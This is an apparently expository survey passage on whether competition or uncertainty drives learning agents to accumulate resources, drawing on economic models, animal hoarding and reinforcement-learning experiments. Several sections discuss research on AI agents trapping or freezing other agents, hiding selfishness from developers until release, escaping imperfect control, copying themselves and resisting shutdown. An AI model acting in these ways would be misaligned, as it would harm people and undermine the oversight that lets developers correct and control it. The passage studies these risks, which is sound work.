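| Users | Each takes | Together they leave | Long-run stock, compared with no fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 35% |
| 2 | 9.1% | 82% | 13% |
| 12 | 4.8% | 43% | 0.02% |

Small differences in the fraction left each season compound into large differences in the stock. With two users, the stock settles at well under half its level with one, and the two together catch about 30 per cent less per season than a sole user. If users maximised their combined reward instead, they would leave 90 per cent of the stock each season, regardless of how many there were.

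Yet no user is greedier than the sole user. Each of two users takes 9.1 per cent of the stock, which is 10 per cent of what the other leaves. Replacing the second user with a seal that ate 9.1 per cent of the fish each season would not change the first user's best policy. The stock shrinks because two users take from it and neither considers the losses it causes the other. Groups of learning agents have depleted common stocks in simulations, but this alone does not show that each agent became more acquisitive.

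The exact match with the sole user's 10 per cent depends on logarithmic reward. A rival lowers the user's return on leaving fish in the water, which encourages catching more now, but also makes the user poorer in future, which encourages leaving more. These two effects cancel with logarithmic reward, but either could be larger with other reward functions.

The model is about conserving, since its users eat their catch at once and cannot store it. If they could, rivals might lead them to store the resource instead of leaving it to grow. Suppose a sack of grain left standing in a field grows to 1.2 sacks by next season, while a sack in a bin remains one sack. A lone agent that wants grain next season should leave it in the field. If a neighbour will take half of whatever is standing, the agent gets only 0.6 of a sack by waiting, so it should harvest now and store the grain, provided the neighbour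 cannot get into the bin. The agent stores more grain because of its neighbour, though less grain exists in total. This is probably the clearest case in which rivalry alone makes an agent accumulate, and it requires a shared stock and a safe private store.

Expectations about a rival also affect how much it makes sense to save. Masoudi and Santugini study two countries whose demand for fish grows over time. A country catches less now if it expects its own demand to grow, so that it has more later, but catches more now if it expects its rival's demand to grow, because it expects less to remain. If the two countries cooperate, growth in either one's demand leads both to catch less.

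Depletion is not the only possible outcome. In Levhari and Mirman's solution, users respond only to the current stock, not to one another's past behaviour. *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game* (Cave, 1987) allows strategies that depend on history in the same fishery, such as holding back for as long as the others do. It gives conditions under which these strategies lead to an efficient outcome, meaning one that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off. *Markov-perfect Nash equilibria in a class of resource games* (Sorger, 1997) shows that a sufficiently productive resource has infinitely many equilibria even when strategies do not depend on history. Users over-exploit the resource in all of them, but some come arbitrarily close to the efficient outcome. If the users are numerous or impatient enough, harvesting as fast as possible is also an equilibrium.

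The theory therefore does not determine what learning agents would do, even when their environment and rewards are fully known. The equilibrium they reach may depend on how they explore, how they start and whether they can remember what others did. Training agents without memory rules out the arrangements that Cave describes.

### Producing, guarding and seizing

In the fishery, users can take from a common stock but cannot fight over it. Economists use "guns versus butter" models to study fighting. In these models, each party divides its resources between producing goods and contesting who gets them. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, trace the first such model to Haavelmo in 1954 and credit Jack Hirshleifer and Herschel Grossman with leading the later work.

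These models rest on a contest function, which turns the two sides' spending on arms into their chances of winning. If party 1 has G₁ arms and party 2 has G₂, a common choice for party 1's chance of winning is

p₁ = G₁ᵐ / (G₁ᵐ + G₂ᵐ)

The number m measures how strongly an advantage in arms affects the outcome. If party 1 has twice as many arms as its rival, it wins about 67 per cent of the time when m is 1, but only about 59 per cent when m is 0.5.

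Suppose each party starts with R units, spends G on arms and uses the rest to produce goods one for one. All the goods go into a pot of 2R − G₁ − G₂, and the winner takes it. One more unit of arms makes the pot one unit smaller, which costs a party with an even chance half a unit on average. When both sides hold G, the extra unit also raises the party's chance of winning by m/(4G), and the pot is 2(R − G). The gain and the cost are equal when

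(m/(4G)) · 2(R − G) = 1/2, which gives G = mR/(m + 1)

If R is 10 and m is 1, each party spends 5 on arms, the pot holds 10, and each can expect 5. If neither spent anything on arms, each could expect 10. But that peace is not stable, because if one side had no arms, the other could take everything with a tiny amount.

The parties in this model are indifferent to risk, so an agent that earns one point per unit eaten has the same reason to arm as they do. It would never save as a precaution, but it should still seize and guard resources if others can contest what it produces. A safe and steady income would not remove this motive. Seizing and guarding can therefore increase an agent's reward in environments where saving does not, so observing them in an experiment does not show that the agents value reserves.

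Starting with more resources helps only a little. Suppose one party has 12 units and the other 8, with m still at 1. Both spend 5 on arms, so the richer party contributes 7 to the pot and the poorer one 3, and each can again expect 5. An extra unit of starting resources adds only a quarter of a unit to what its owner can expect, compared with a full unit if the owner were alone. Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power. It arises because the poorer side gains more from fighting than from producing, and Garfinkel and Skaperdas note that it may not hold if the two sides' production is combined differently.

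They also analyse a contest over a fixed prize that nobody has to produce, in which doubling the prize doubles each side's spending on arms. If stored grain is such a prize, accumulating more gives neighbours more reason to fight for it and its owner more reason to defend it.

In Gonzalez's *The use of coercion in society*, each agent divides its time between producing goods, guarding its own and seizing those of others. An agent that spends x on guarding, while others spend z on seizing, keeps the fraction d·xᵐ/(d·xᵐ + zᵐ) of what it produces, where d measures how effective guarding is compared with seizing. When all agents divide their time the same way, each spends m/(d + 1 + 2m) of it on guarding and the same amount on seizing. If d and m are both 1, each agent spends a quarter of its time on guarding, a quarter on seizing and half on production. If guarding is nine times as effective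 as seizing and m is still 1, guarding and seizing each take a twelfth. Higher productivity doesn't change these figures, because it increases the gains from seizing goods as well as from producing them.

Agents need not all behave alike, so a population average can hide differences between them. Gonzalez also considers a version in which seizing takes all of an agent's time, so each agent must be either a producer or a raider. When d and m are both 1, about 62 per cent of agents become raiders, and the producers spend about 38 per cent of their time guarding.

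Gonzalez then lets agents invest over many seasons, which is closer to accumulation. Each agent has logarithmic reward and divides its output among eating, productive stock such as tools, and the means to guard and seize. The table shows the split that follows from Gonzalez's solution when γ is 0.8 and m is 1.

| Property | Productive stock | Guarding and seizing | Eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully secure | 80% | 0% | 20% |
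| Insecure, guarding three times as effective as seizing | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Insecure, guarding and seizing equally effective | 40% | 40% | 20% |

In the middle row, rivals make the agent set aside 90 per cent of its output instead of 80 per cent. It accumulates more in total, but puts a smaller share of its output into productive stock. When guarding and seizing are equally effective, the agent sets aside the same total as it would with secure property, but half of it goes on conflict. Whether rivals increase accumulation in this model therefore depends on how well the agent can defend itself and whether fences and weapons count as accumulation.

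Insecurity can make an agent refuse something useful. Gonzalez describes two investors who can each choose any of several technologies for free before they produce, guard and seize. If m is 1 and guarding has no great advantage over seizing, both choose the worst technology available. A more productive agent gives up more output for every unit it diverts to fighting, so it fights less and ends up with a smaller share of the total. More capability is therefore not always worth having, though this result depends on each side committing to its technology in advance.

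All of these results depend on m, and in 2007 Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no attempt to estimate contest functions from data. In a training environment, the experimenter sets the equivalent of m by deciding, for example, how long a blow disables a rival and whether the winner gets the loser's goods. Training cannot reward seizing if no action can affect another agent's holdings, and it may reward little besides seizing if one easy action transfers everything.

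### How one agent's options affect another's

The theorems about POWER, an agent's average prospects over many possible goals, concern an agent alone in its environment. The measure is awkward to extend to several agents because each agent's best policy depends on what the others do, and a game can have several equilibria with different values.

Stavrianos made an early attempt with Alex Turner. The main result, described in a follow-up post, *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, is that POWER is scarce in constant-sum games. The players' payoffs in these games always add up to the same total, so one player can do better only if others do worse. Games at the opposite extreme give all players the same payoff, so they have no such conflict. Most environments lie between these extremes.

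Researchers at the company Gladstone AI calculated POWER for two agents on small grids. Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, avoid the problem of multiple equilibria by having the agents adapt in turn. One agent stands for a human and the other for a powerful AI. The human agent receives a reward function and finds its best policy while the AI agent moves at random. The researchers then freeze that policy, and the AI agent finds its own best policy against it. They repeat this for many pairs of reward functions and calculate

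POWER_H(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V_H(s) − R_H(s)]

Here R_H(s) is the human agent's reward in state s, and V_H(s) is the discounted reward it collects from s onwards when it keeps its old policy after the AI agent has adapted. The AI agent's POWER has the same form, but its policy is still optimal. The human agent's POWER therefore measures how well it does with an outdated policy, not how well it could do if it adapted in return.

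A human agent and an AI agent can each stand on any square of a 3 by 3 grid, which gives 81 joint states. They can share a square, so neither can block the other. When they always have the same goal, their POWER is identical in every state. The human agent even has slightly more POWER when it is in a corner and the AI agent is in the centre than when their positions are reversed, because the AI agent makes better use of the central square for both.

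Even when the two agents' goals are independent, states that give one agent more POWER tend to give the other less, with a correlation of about −0.5 across the 81 states. The human agent has the most POWER when it is in the centre and the AI agent is in a corner. The AI agent's POWER hardly depends on where the human agent is, apparently because it can exploit the frozen policy from almost anywhere.

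To test how similar the agents' goals must be to remove this conflict, the researchers gave the agents the same reward function with some probability and independent ones otherwise. The correlation between the agents' POWER reached zero when the correlation between their goals was about 0.2. That figure depends on the grid and on how the goals were mixed, so it is not a general threshold.

The negative correlation also depends heavily on how the researchers defined a goal. They drew a separate random reward for every joint state, so each agent's reward depends on both agents' positions. When the AI agent moves one square, the human agent faces a new set of rewards across the whole grid. If each agent's reward depended only on its own square, neither could affect the other on this grid, and the correlation would be zero. The result therefore shows that agents with unrelated goals come into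 conflict when each cares about something the other controls, but not that sharing a space is enough to cause conflict.

Harris and simonsdsuo then moved to a maze with 31 open squares and 961 joint states, again with independent goals. The POWER correlation was about −0.54 for short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1) and about −0.32 for far-sighted agents (γ = 0.99). The researchers next barred agents from sharing a square, which left 930 states and let the agents block each other.

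Blocking brought both correlations to about −0.45, so it reduced the conflict between short-sighted agents and increased it between far-sighted ones. Two short-sighted agents both have more POWER when they keep apart, because side by side they get in each other's way. A far-sighted AI agent has the most POWER when the human agent is in a dead-end corridor and the AI agent can reach the exit in time to trap it. This advantage appeared fairly abruptly once γ rose above about 0.9. Trapping is exclusion in the sense used here, since the AI agent benefits from keeping the human agent away from squares that the AI agent may not need.

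The researchers describe their results as existence proofs based on a few examples, and note that the AI agent's initial random policy affects the outcome. The evidence on accumulation is even more limited. They calculated the best policies directly, so the grids do not show what agents would learn by trial and error. Only one agent adapts to the other's final behaviour, so there is no arms race in which each keeps responding to the other. The agents also have only options, not goods.

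In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained the adapting agent instead of calculating its policy. They placed a user, an assistant that learns to help the user, and a bystander on 5-by-5 grids. They measured the bystander's empowerment, meaning how much its next three actions affect the state that follows, and counted the bystander as disempowered if its empowerment was lower than with an assistant that acted at random.

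The trained assistants disempowered the bystander in 27 to 96 per cent of layouts, depending on the kind of assistant and its training objective. The tests covered four kinds of assistant and two objectives, with 100 random layouts for each kind. Both extremes came from assistants that could move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps. The one trained to infer and serve the user's goal disempowered the bystander in 96 per cent of layouts, often by freezing the bystander whenever it moved near the user. The one trained to increase the user's own empowerment did so in 27 per cent. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise, while the other already allowed for random movement and had less reason to stop it.

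Some of these figures are hard to interpret because they are measured against a random assistant. In one layout, the bystander started trapped behind a box, and the trained assistant never moved it because doing so did not help the user. A random assistant would sometimes move the box by accident, so an assistant that did nothing could count as disempowering the bystander. The freezing is stronger evidence of disempowerment because the assistant actively prevented the bystander from moving.

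The user and the bystander both followed fixed route-planning rules, so only the assistant was learning. Exclusion therefore arose even in single-agent training. By the equivalence at the start of this section, the assistant would have had the same reason to freeze an obstacle that moved around the grid and affected the user's progress as the bystander did.

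## Evidence from evolution, animals and people

Competition can shape agents that never meet a rival in training. If people copy some agents more often than others, the traits of the favoured agents spread, regardless of what each agent learned. Zador and LeCun had argued that AI systems lack a drive to dominate because they never went through natural selection. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI systems are likely to go through it because competition among developers meets the conditions for natural selection.

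### Selection among AI systems

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later individuals must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. Hendrycks argues that AI development meets all three. Companies, armies and private users want different agents, so agents will vary. Developers modify old agents or reuse their designs and training data, so new agents will resemble their predecessors. Customers will adopt some agents more than others. These conditions can be met without genes, as in Hendrycks's example of web browsers, which spread or died out within a few decades as users switched and companies imitated the winner.

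Hendrycks then argues that selection favours selfishness, by which he means behaviour that helps an agent spread at the expense of others, whether or not it intends this. An agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so it will do worse whenever an undetected offence would help it. He expects companies under pressure to adopt the second kind. He also expects agents to last longer if they gain influence or make themselves hard to switch off.

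The rivals in this argument are mostly companies and their products, and they need not be present in training. An agent could train alone on the island and still be a product of competition if its developer made fifty versions and sold the one that had collected the most in its bin.

Hendrycks relies on the Price equation, a general formula for how the average of a trait changes between generations. If copies are exact, it reduces to

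Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z could be the number of sacks an agent stores, w the number of copies people make of it, and z̄ and w̄ the averages. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if people make more copies of the agents that store more. Suppose five agents store two sacks each and five store none, an average of one. If people make three copies of each hoarder and one of each other agent, the average among the copies rises to 1.5. If they make one copy of each hoarder and three of each other agent, it falls to 0.5. Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases, so selection will act on hoarding, but the direction depends on who decides which agents to copy, and why.

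In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions, but observe that dog breeding does too. Breeders kill aggressive dogs or stop them from mating, and many breeds have become meek and obedient as a result. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that test AI systems are domesticated, since people choose which models to develop, release and discard.

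Boudry and Friederich add that domestication does not guarantee safety, because breeders have also selected fighting dogs for viciousness. A docile agent can also hoard. For example, a customer may well prefer an obedient purchasing agent that keeps large reserves, because it never runs out of anything.

Hendrycks expects competition to make developers less cautious. Boudry and Friederich respond that aviation and nuclear power became safer in competitive industries because customers, regulators and courts punished accidents. They admit that AI has more uses than a reactor and is harder to inspect. The comparison is weakest on inspection because, unlike a plane crash, an agent gathering slightly more resources than it needs may go unnoticed by its developer.

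An agent that understands how its developers select agents might also hide its selfishness until after release. Boudry and Friederich reply that such an agent must already be selfish, so the objection doesn't explain where the selfishness comes from. Their reply succeeds if the objection relies on selection alone. But an agent might first learn to value resources because they are useful, as Omohundro and Bostrom argue, and imperfect testing might then fail to remove that tendency. Boudry and Friederich leave this possibility outside the scope of their paper.

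Boudry and Friederich also concede that AI systems would have "gone feral" if they began copying themselves without supervision, with differences between the copies, and competed for computing time and money. They would expect many generations of this to produce systems that seek dominance and resist being switched off.

The dispute resumed in 2026, when two biologists and an AI researcher sided with Hendrycks. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in an open environment. They warn that any imperfect attempt to control AI reproduction will select for traits that help systems escape, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species*. Boudry responded in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that AI is further from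 the ecosystem scenario than they suggest.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry*, citing Hendrycks, that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because developers can judge a complex system only by its behaviour and their tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They add that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting by exploiting weaknesses in other computers, though they grant that evolution did not produce this ability. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry concedes that developers may understand little of what happens inside such systems, but notes that dog breeders worked for thousands of years without knowing genetics. He supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

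Both sides therefore agree that uncontrolled reproduction among rivals would probably produce systems that gather resources, but they disagree about how close we are to such reproduction. Their evidence is mostly analogy, and none of it measures how much any agent stores.

### Storing food among thieves

Many animals store food, and the harshness of their winters and the risk of theft both vary. In 1978, Malte Andersson and John Krebs published the standard model of how hoarding could persist when an animal that stores nothing can eat what others have hidden. In their model, hoarding is stable only if the owner is sufficiently more likely than other animals to recover its own store.

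A simplified version shows why. Suppose ten birds share a wood. A seed eaten in autumn is worth 1, and the same seed eaten in winter is worth v. One bird hides a seed, which it later finds with probability p, while each other bird finds it with probability q. By hiding the seed, the bird gives up 1 and can expect pv, so storing pays if pv > 1. A freeloader in the same wood eats its own seed in autumn and can also expect qv from the hidden one. The hoarder does better than the freeloader only if pv > 1 + qv, or

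(p − q)v > 1

If the owner has no advantage, then p equals q, and this condition fails no matter how hard the winter is. The table assumes that some bird always finds the seed. Its figures follow from the two conditions and do not come from a published study.

| Owner's advantage over each rival | Owner's chance of finding the seed | Storing pays the owner if v is above | Owner beats a freeloader if v is above |
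|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10 | never |
| 3 times as likely | 25% | 4 | 6 |
| 10 times as likely | 53% | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| No other birds | 100% | 1 | no freeloaders |

In every row, rivals make storing food harder to justify. A bird on its own should store whenever food is worth more in winter than in autumn.

The last two columns also correspond to different ways of shaping behaviour. The first of these applies to an agent that learns from its own reward, because what matters is whether it earns more by storing than by not storing. The second applies to selection within a flock, where what matters is how the hoarder does relative to its neighbours, and to training that copies the highest-scoring agents. Such training could eliminate storing even where every agent would gain from it.

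In *A game theoretical model of the evolution of food hoarding*, Smulders (1998) finds that hoarding can evolve in group-living birds such as tits under less restrictive conditions than Andersson and Krebs found. If winters are severe enough, hoarders can spread without memory or any other special means of finding their own stores.

Animals that hoard food often lose 2 to 30 per cent of their stores per day to thieves, according to Vander Wall and Jenkins's (2003) literature survey, *Reciprocal pilferage and the evolution of food-hoarding behavior*. A store losing 2 per cent a day would shrink to about 16 per cent of its original size after 90 days, and one losing 30 per cent a day would shrink to less than 3 per cent after ten. Zwolak, Clement and colleagues (2021), in *Mast seeding promotes evolution of scatter-hoarding*, report that most rodent studies find owners only two to four times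 as likely as other animals to recover a store, though some birds with specialised spatial memory do much better.

Some of the measured theft rates may be too high. *Incomplete recovery of seeds from scatterhoards by granivorous rodents* reports that kangaroo rats raided 108 of 210 stores in one night, but the experimenters had made those stores. Penner (2013), in *Are High Pilferage Rates Influenced by Experimental Design?*, asks whether researchers raise theft rates by putting out food, as they commonly do to attract animals to a site.

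Vander Wall and Jenkins explain how storing could survive such losses. Many small rodents and birds live alone in overlapping ranges, so an animal that loses seeds to a neighbour can later steal from the neighbour's stores. Each animal acts in its own interest, though the result looks like cooperation. Their model suggests that the system can resist cheats that steal without storing. Relatedness explains little of the tolerance for theft, except in a few species such as beavers and acorn woodpeckers.

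This account appears incomplete. It implies that animals should put their effort into stealing rather than protecting their stores, but Zwolak and colleagues point out that several species take costly precautions against theft. Owners may also keep more than would be expected from the theft rates. Daly, Jacobs and colleagues (1992) gave nine kangaroo rats dyed food and looked for the dye in droppings. Other rodents had stolen extensively from five of them, but those five still used their stores at least as much as any single thief did. This shows that an owner can get more from its store than any one thief does, but nine animals are too few to show how often that happens.

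### Winter without thieves

Animals could store food to survive a lean season, even if there were no thieves. In *Caching in or falling back at the Sevilleta*, Yeakel, Bhat and Newsome (2019) calculated the best policy for a desert rodent in New Mexico whose stores no other animal raids. Each day the rodent can stay at home and eat from its store, or go out to forage. It can store seeds but has to eat leaves at once. The store decays at a constant rate and holds at most 50 days' food. The model covers three 100-day seasons and includes the risks of starving and of dying from other causes.

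In Yeakel and colleagues' model of a food-storing animal, when the timing of the seasons became less certain, the best policy relied less on leaves and put more effort into seeds that could replenish the store. This resembles precautionary saving by households in economic models. The kind of uncertainty also matters, because earlier models of day-to-day luck in foraging favoured building up body fat instead. Yeakel and colleagues score the animal partly on the food left in its store at the end of the year, which gives it some reason to store food even when the seasons are predictable. But the scoring is the same when they are unpredictable, so it cannot explain the shift by itself.

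In the wild, a variable food supply also changes how many animals are around to steal stored food. Zwolak and colleagues modelled mice that feed on beech seeds, which the trees produce in large quantities only every few years. The mice multiply after a big crop and then starve, so few are left to steal when the next big crop falls. In a year of plenty, a mouse also loses little by hiding seeds, because it could hardly have used them right away. Both effects favour storing, and they are strongest when big crops are far apart and the difference between years is large. The model holds the average crop constant, so variation alone produces these effects. Part of the benefit still comes from having fewer rivals, so a field study that found more storing where crops vary could not attribute it to the food supply alone.

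Animals that live alone can still have rivals. Schmidt and Ostfeld (2008) note that even asocial species often store food in a social setting, which may include other species. A solitary squirrel that shares a wood with many mice and jays is therefore a poor model for a lone agent on an island.

Phillips, Robinson and Davey (1969), in *Food hoarding behaviour in the golden hamster (Mesocricetus auratus)*, limited the time that hamsters had access to food. The hamsters did not eat more at each meal, but they carried more food to their hoards. Those that could keep their hoards stayed at about the same weight as hamsters with unlimited food, while those that couldn't keep them lost weight rapidly. The experimenters did not change the number of rivals, so scarcity was enough to increase hoarding in an animal that already hoards.

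### What animals inherit and what they learn

The hamsters' response appeared within their lifetimes, but they need not have learned it by trial and error. Selection can produce an inherited rule such as "carry more away when food is scarce", and thieves that raided the hamsters' ancestors may have helped to shape it. An animal that stores food before its first winter cannot have learned from experience that stores are useful in winter. A new learning agent inherits no such rule, unless its designers build in something similar through its reward or starting policy.

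Experiments that vary an animal's own experience of theft come closer to showing learning. In 2001 Stephanie Preston and Lucia Jacobs tested Merriam's kangaroo rats, which live alone. The presence of another kangaroo rat did not change how they stored food, but after a theft they shifted from scattering it in many small stores towards keeping it in one larder, which is easier to defend. But a larder puts all the food at risk at once, and Daly and colleagues suggest that wild kangaroo rats scatter their food to avoid a catastrophic loss. Theft can therefore lead animals either to scatter food or to store it together, depending on whether they can guard a single site.

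In 2001, Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton let scrub jays hide food either in private or while another jay watched. Each bird could later recover its food in private. Jays that had previously stolen from others moved much of their food to new places if another bird had watched them hide it, but jays that had watched others hide food and never stolen any did not. Because the groups differed in their past experience, this is good evidence that experience with theft affects how a jay protects its stores. The result concerns hiding places, though, and does not show that the jays learned to accumulate more.

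Willow tits are small birds that spend the winter in flocks. In the field, they store more food as the conditions ahead get worse, and subordinate birds store more than dominant ones. The amount they store therefore seems to depend on both the season and the other birds in the flock, at least in a species that evolved with both.

Comparisons between species cannot easily separate the two causes. Careau (2007) notes that hoarding is usually more common at high latitudes, and that theft from stores is more likely in open country. Much of the Arctic is both cold and open, so a species there may hoard because of the winter, even though theft is more likely. Diet also matters, because dry seeds keep and leaves may not. Body size matters too. In the model by Yeakel and colleagues, animals under about 50 grams need very large stores to make up for uncertain seasons, while heavier ones can manage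 with much less. A researcher who simply compared social hoarders with solitary ones could mistake any of these differences for an effect of rivals.

### People with insecure property

Experiments can assign people to conditions that would occur together in nature. In *Can Foreign Aid Buy Investment?*, Bruner and Oxoby (2008) had 58 people play a laboratory version of Gonzalez's model of producing, guarding and seizing. In each of 20 periods, the computer paired players at random and gave each 10 laboratory dollars. They could invest the money, spend it on guarding their own investment or seizing their partner's, or keep it safely.

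In the experiment, an investment grew either threefold or fivefold, and guarding was either two or four times as effective as seizing. Every player faced all four combinations. The model predicts that players will invest 60 per cent of their money and spend 20 per cent each on guarding and seizing when guarding is twice as effective. When it is four times as effective, they should invest about 71 per cent and spend about 14 per cent on each of the others. As in Gonzalez's original model, the return on investment should make no difference to these shares.

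| Protection of property | Growth of investment | Invested | Guarding | Seizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 3 times | 49.3% | 21.4% | 27.5% |
| Weaker | 5 times | 50.6% | 21.6% | 26.9% |
| Stronger | 3 times | 57.3% | 25.4% | 15.8% |
| Stronger | 5 times | 60.8% | 22.8% | 15.3% |

Stronger protection cut spending on seizing by more than 40 per cent, and players invested most of the money saved. Spending on guarding did not fall, although it was predicted to, and it rose when investments grew threefold. Bruner and Oxoby suggest that people may stay suspicious for a while after their property becomes safer. Under the stronger protection, players invested slightly more when returns were higher, but this effect was no longer statistically significant once the analysis allowed for differences between players and periods.

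The experiment is good evidence that insecurity makes people spend more on taking from one another. It provides little evidence about saving, because players started each period with a new 10 dollars and could carry nothing over. They also had little reason to keep their money, since even with weaker protection and threefold growth, a dollar invested would return two dollars if both players behaved as the model predicted. Because everyone had a partner who could steal, the results cannot show what people would have done alone.

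The players were also adults who already knew about theft. They had five practice periods and saw their results after every round, but their spending on conflict did not change detectably over the 20 periods that counted. Most of them were probably applying existing habits rather than learning from the game how much to guard and seize.

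## Experiments that train one agent alone

Unlike Bruner and Oxoby's players, a neural network with random starting weights has no existing habits, so if it has built up a reserve by the end of training, something in its training or reward caused it to save. Several economists have given learning agents a household's saving problem, in which each agent is alone and is rewarded only for consuming. In theory, an uncertain income can make a reserve worthwhile for such an agent. These experiments test whether the agent learns to build one by trial and error.

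### Starting from nothing

In *Learning from zero*, Shi (2022) trained an agent that starts without information about how its economy works or what its own preferences are. Each period the agent has some output and chooses what fraction to consume. The rest becomes capital, and k units of capital produce z·k^0.4 units of output in the next period, where z is a random shock. The reward for consuming c units is ln c. Capital lasts only one period, so an agent that consumes all its output has nothing to consume afterwards.

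The agent uses an actor-critic method, named after its two networks. The actor takes the current output and returns the fraction to eat. The critic takes an output and a fraction and estimates the total discounted reward that will follow. Each period, the agent adds random noise to the actor's choice, eats, and records what happened. It then draws a batch of past experiences from memory and moves the critic's estimates closer to the reward received plus the critic's estimate for the next period. Finally, it adjusts the actor towards fractions with higher critic estimates. The noise, which makes the agent explore, shrinks during training but never disappears.

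For this economy the best policy has an exact formula. With Shi's discount factor of 0.99, the agent should save 0.4 × 0.99, or 39.6 per cent, of its output in every period. (The sole user of Levhari and Mirman's fishery follows the same rule.)

Shi compared three agents that differed only in how much they explored. The agent with the middle level of exploration noise came very close to the best policy and consumed almost as much as an agent that knew the solution. The least exploratory agent consumed nearly everything it had, while the most exploratory invested nearly everything, and both earned less reward than the middle one. Shi charts these gaps but gives no figures for them.

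An experimenter who trained only the first of these two agents might have concluded that solitary agents do not save, and one who trained only the second might have reported hoarding. Neither result would have depended on rivals or on what was best for the agent. Shi also points out that the right amount of noise varies from one problem to another.

The middle agent learned to save part of its output without a competitor. But it had to invest some output to produce anything in the next period, and the shocks gave it no reason to save more. Next period's output is worth ln z + 0.4 ln k, where z is the shock and k is the amount invested. Saving affects only the second term, so the best share to save is 39.6 per cent whether z is risky or certain. Shi's experiment therefore tests whether an agent can learn to provide for the future, but not whether uncertainty makes it provide more.

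A simulation in Rawat's survey comes closer to that second question. An agent receives between 1 and 5 units of income each period, 3.8 on average, and can save at 2 per cent interest but not borrow. Its reward is −1/c, where c is consumption, so an extra unit is very valuable when consumption is low. Rawat calculated the best policy exactly and also trained an agent by Q-learning. After 100,000 episodes, the trained agent's consumption differed from that of the best policy at no more than one level of wealth.

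That policy does involve saving. Under Rawat's settings, an agent with 5 units gives up 0.05 of reward by keeping one of them, and gains about 0.08 on average in the next period even if it then eats everything. With a discount factor of 0.95, an agent with a sure income would eventually run its savings down, so this agent's long-run savings are a precaution against uncertain income. This is probably the most direct demonstration here that a lone learner can learn to keep a reserve. It is also a very easy case, with a handful of wealth levels and a reward function that favours saving.

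In both experiments, the agent also doesn't have to discover that storage exists, as it would in many environments, because it only decides how much of what it has to use now and how much to save. In a video game, an agent might have to pick up an apple, carry it to a chest and come back for it much later before it received any reward for the trip. If the agent failed to learn that sequence, its failure would be weak evidence about whether a reserve was useful.

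### Preparing for worse than expected

Rawat also trained "robust" agents, which allow for worse luck than the usual odds suggest. An ordinary agent maximises its expected reward under one set of income odds. A robust agent considers a range of odds close to those, judges each action by the odds that are worst for it, and picks the action that does best on that test. This gives more weight to the incomes that would leave the agent worst off.

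Robust agents consumed less at each level of wealth and built up a larger buffer. Rawat then tested all agents in an economy where average income had fallen from 3.8 to 2.4. The ordinary policy's total reward was 76.0 per cent worse there than under the original odds, compared with 71.5 per cent for the most cautious policy. An agent that knew the new odds in advance did only 39.2 per cent worse. In normal times, the ordinary and most cautious policies' rewards differed by only about 0.1 per cent.

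Rawat wrote the agents' pessimism into the objective; nothing they had experienced made them pessimistic. The learning version used the normal income odds to work out the worst case. The experiment is a slightly awkward example of solitary training, because its mathematics is that of a game against an opponent who sees the agent's choice and then picks the odds that hurt it most. The environment contains no such opponent, but the agent saves more because it plans as though it did. A designer can therefore produce some of the effects of rivalry in an agent trained alone.

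Sometimes a lone agent stocks too much because it has learned badly. In another of Rawat's simulations, an agent runs a shop for ten periods. Demand is usually modest but occasionally jumps. Each sale earns 5, each unit ordered costs 2, each unsold unit costs 1 to keep, and each customer turned away costs 8. The best policy orders 2.56 units on average across stock levels. The trained agent ordered 3.21 units and earned about 14 per cent less.

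When Rawat had the same network choose by its worst 5 per cent of outcomes, a more cautious rule, it ordered an average of 2.99 units. This was still too many but fewer than before, so caution does not explain the excess. Those averages give equal weight to every stock level, including any that the shop seldom reaches, so they may overstate how much the network over-ordered in practice. Even so, a full warehouse is weak evidence that an agent has learned to prefer holding stock unless the experimenter also knows how much the best policy would have held.

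The shop example also shows that an agent can have a reason to keep a reserve without a curved reward function like the ones above. The shop agent's reward is the total money it makes, with no preference for a steady income. Spare stock is worth holding because demand is uncertain and a shortage is expensive, even though stock beyond what customers want earns nothing. An apple-eating agent that gets one point for every apple could have a similar reason to store apples if the number it needed varied from day to day and it lost points for falling short.

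### Saving more after hard times

The agents described so far either learned a saving rule or had caution written into their goal. In *Reinforcement Learning and Consumption-Savings Behavior*, Kaplowitz (2026) studies how an agent's own history affects its saving, aiming to explain two findings about American households. The first is that people who have experienced more unemployment spend less than others with the same wealth and income. The second is that unemployed people who used to have little money spend more of a government payment than those who used to have a lot.

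Kaplowitz simulated 50 households for 50 quarters. They never interact or learn from one another. An employed household earns 1 unit a quarter, equal to $9,042, and has about a 6 per cent chance of losing its job by the next quarter. An unemployed household earns 0.47 units and has about a 39 per cent chance of finding work. Households cannot borrow, and their reward is the logarithm of what they consume.

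Each household has a neural network that estimates how valuable a given amount of savings will be. Kaplowitz first trained this network to match the exact solution, so every household began with a nearly perfect policy. Each quarter after that, a household chose the amount of savings its network estimated to be most valuable, found out whether it had work, and compared its new prospects with the network's prediction. If they were worse, it lowered the network's estimate. Because all the households started with the same network, only their experiences and starting wealth could make them behave differently.

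Lowering the estimated value of savings makes a household save more because the network cannot correct one estimate in isolation. A disappointing quarter lowers the estimate most at the household's present level of savings, and less at levels further away. The household's next decision depends on how much better off it expects to be with slightly more savings than it has now, and that difference can grow even as the estimates for both levels fall.

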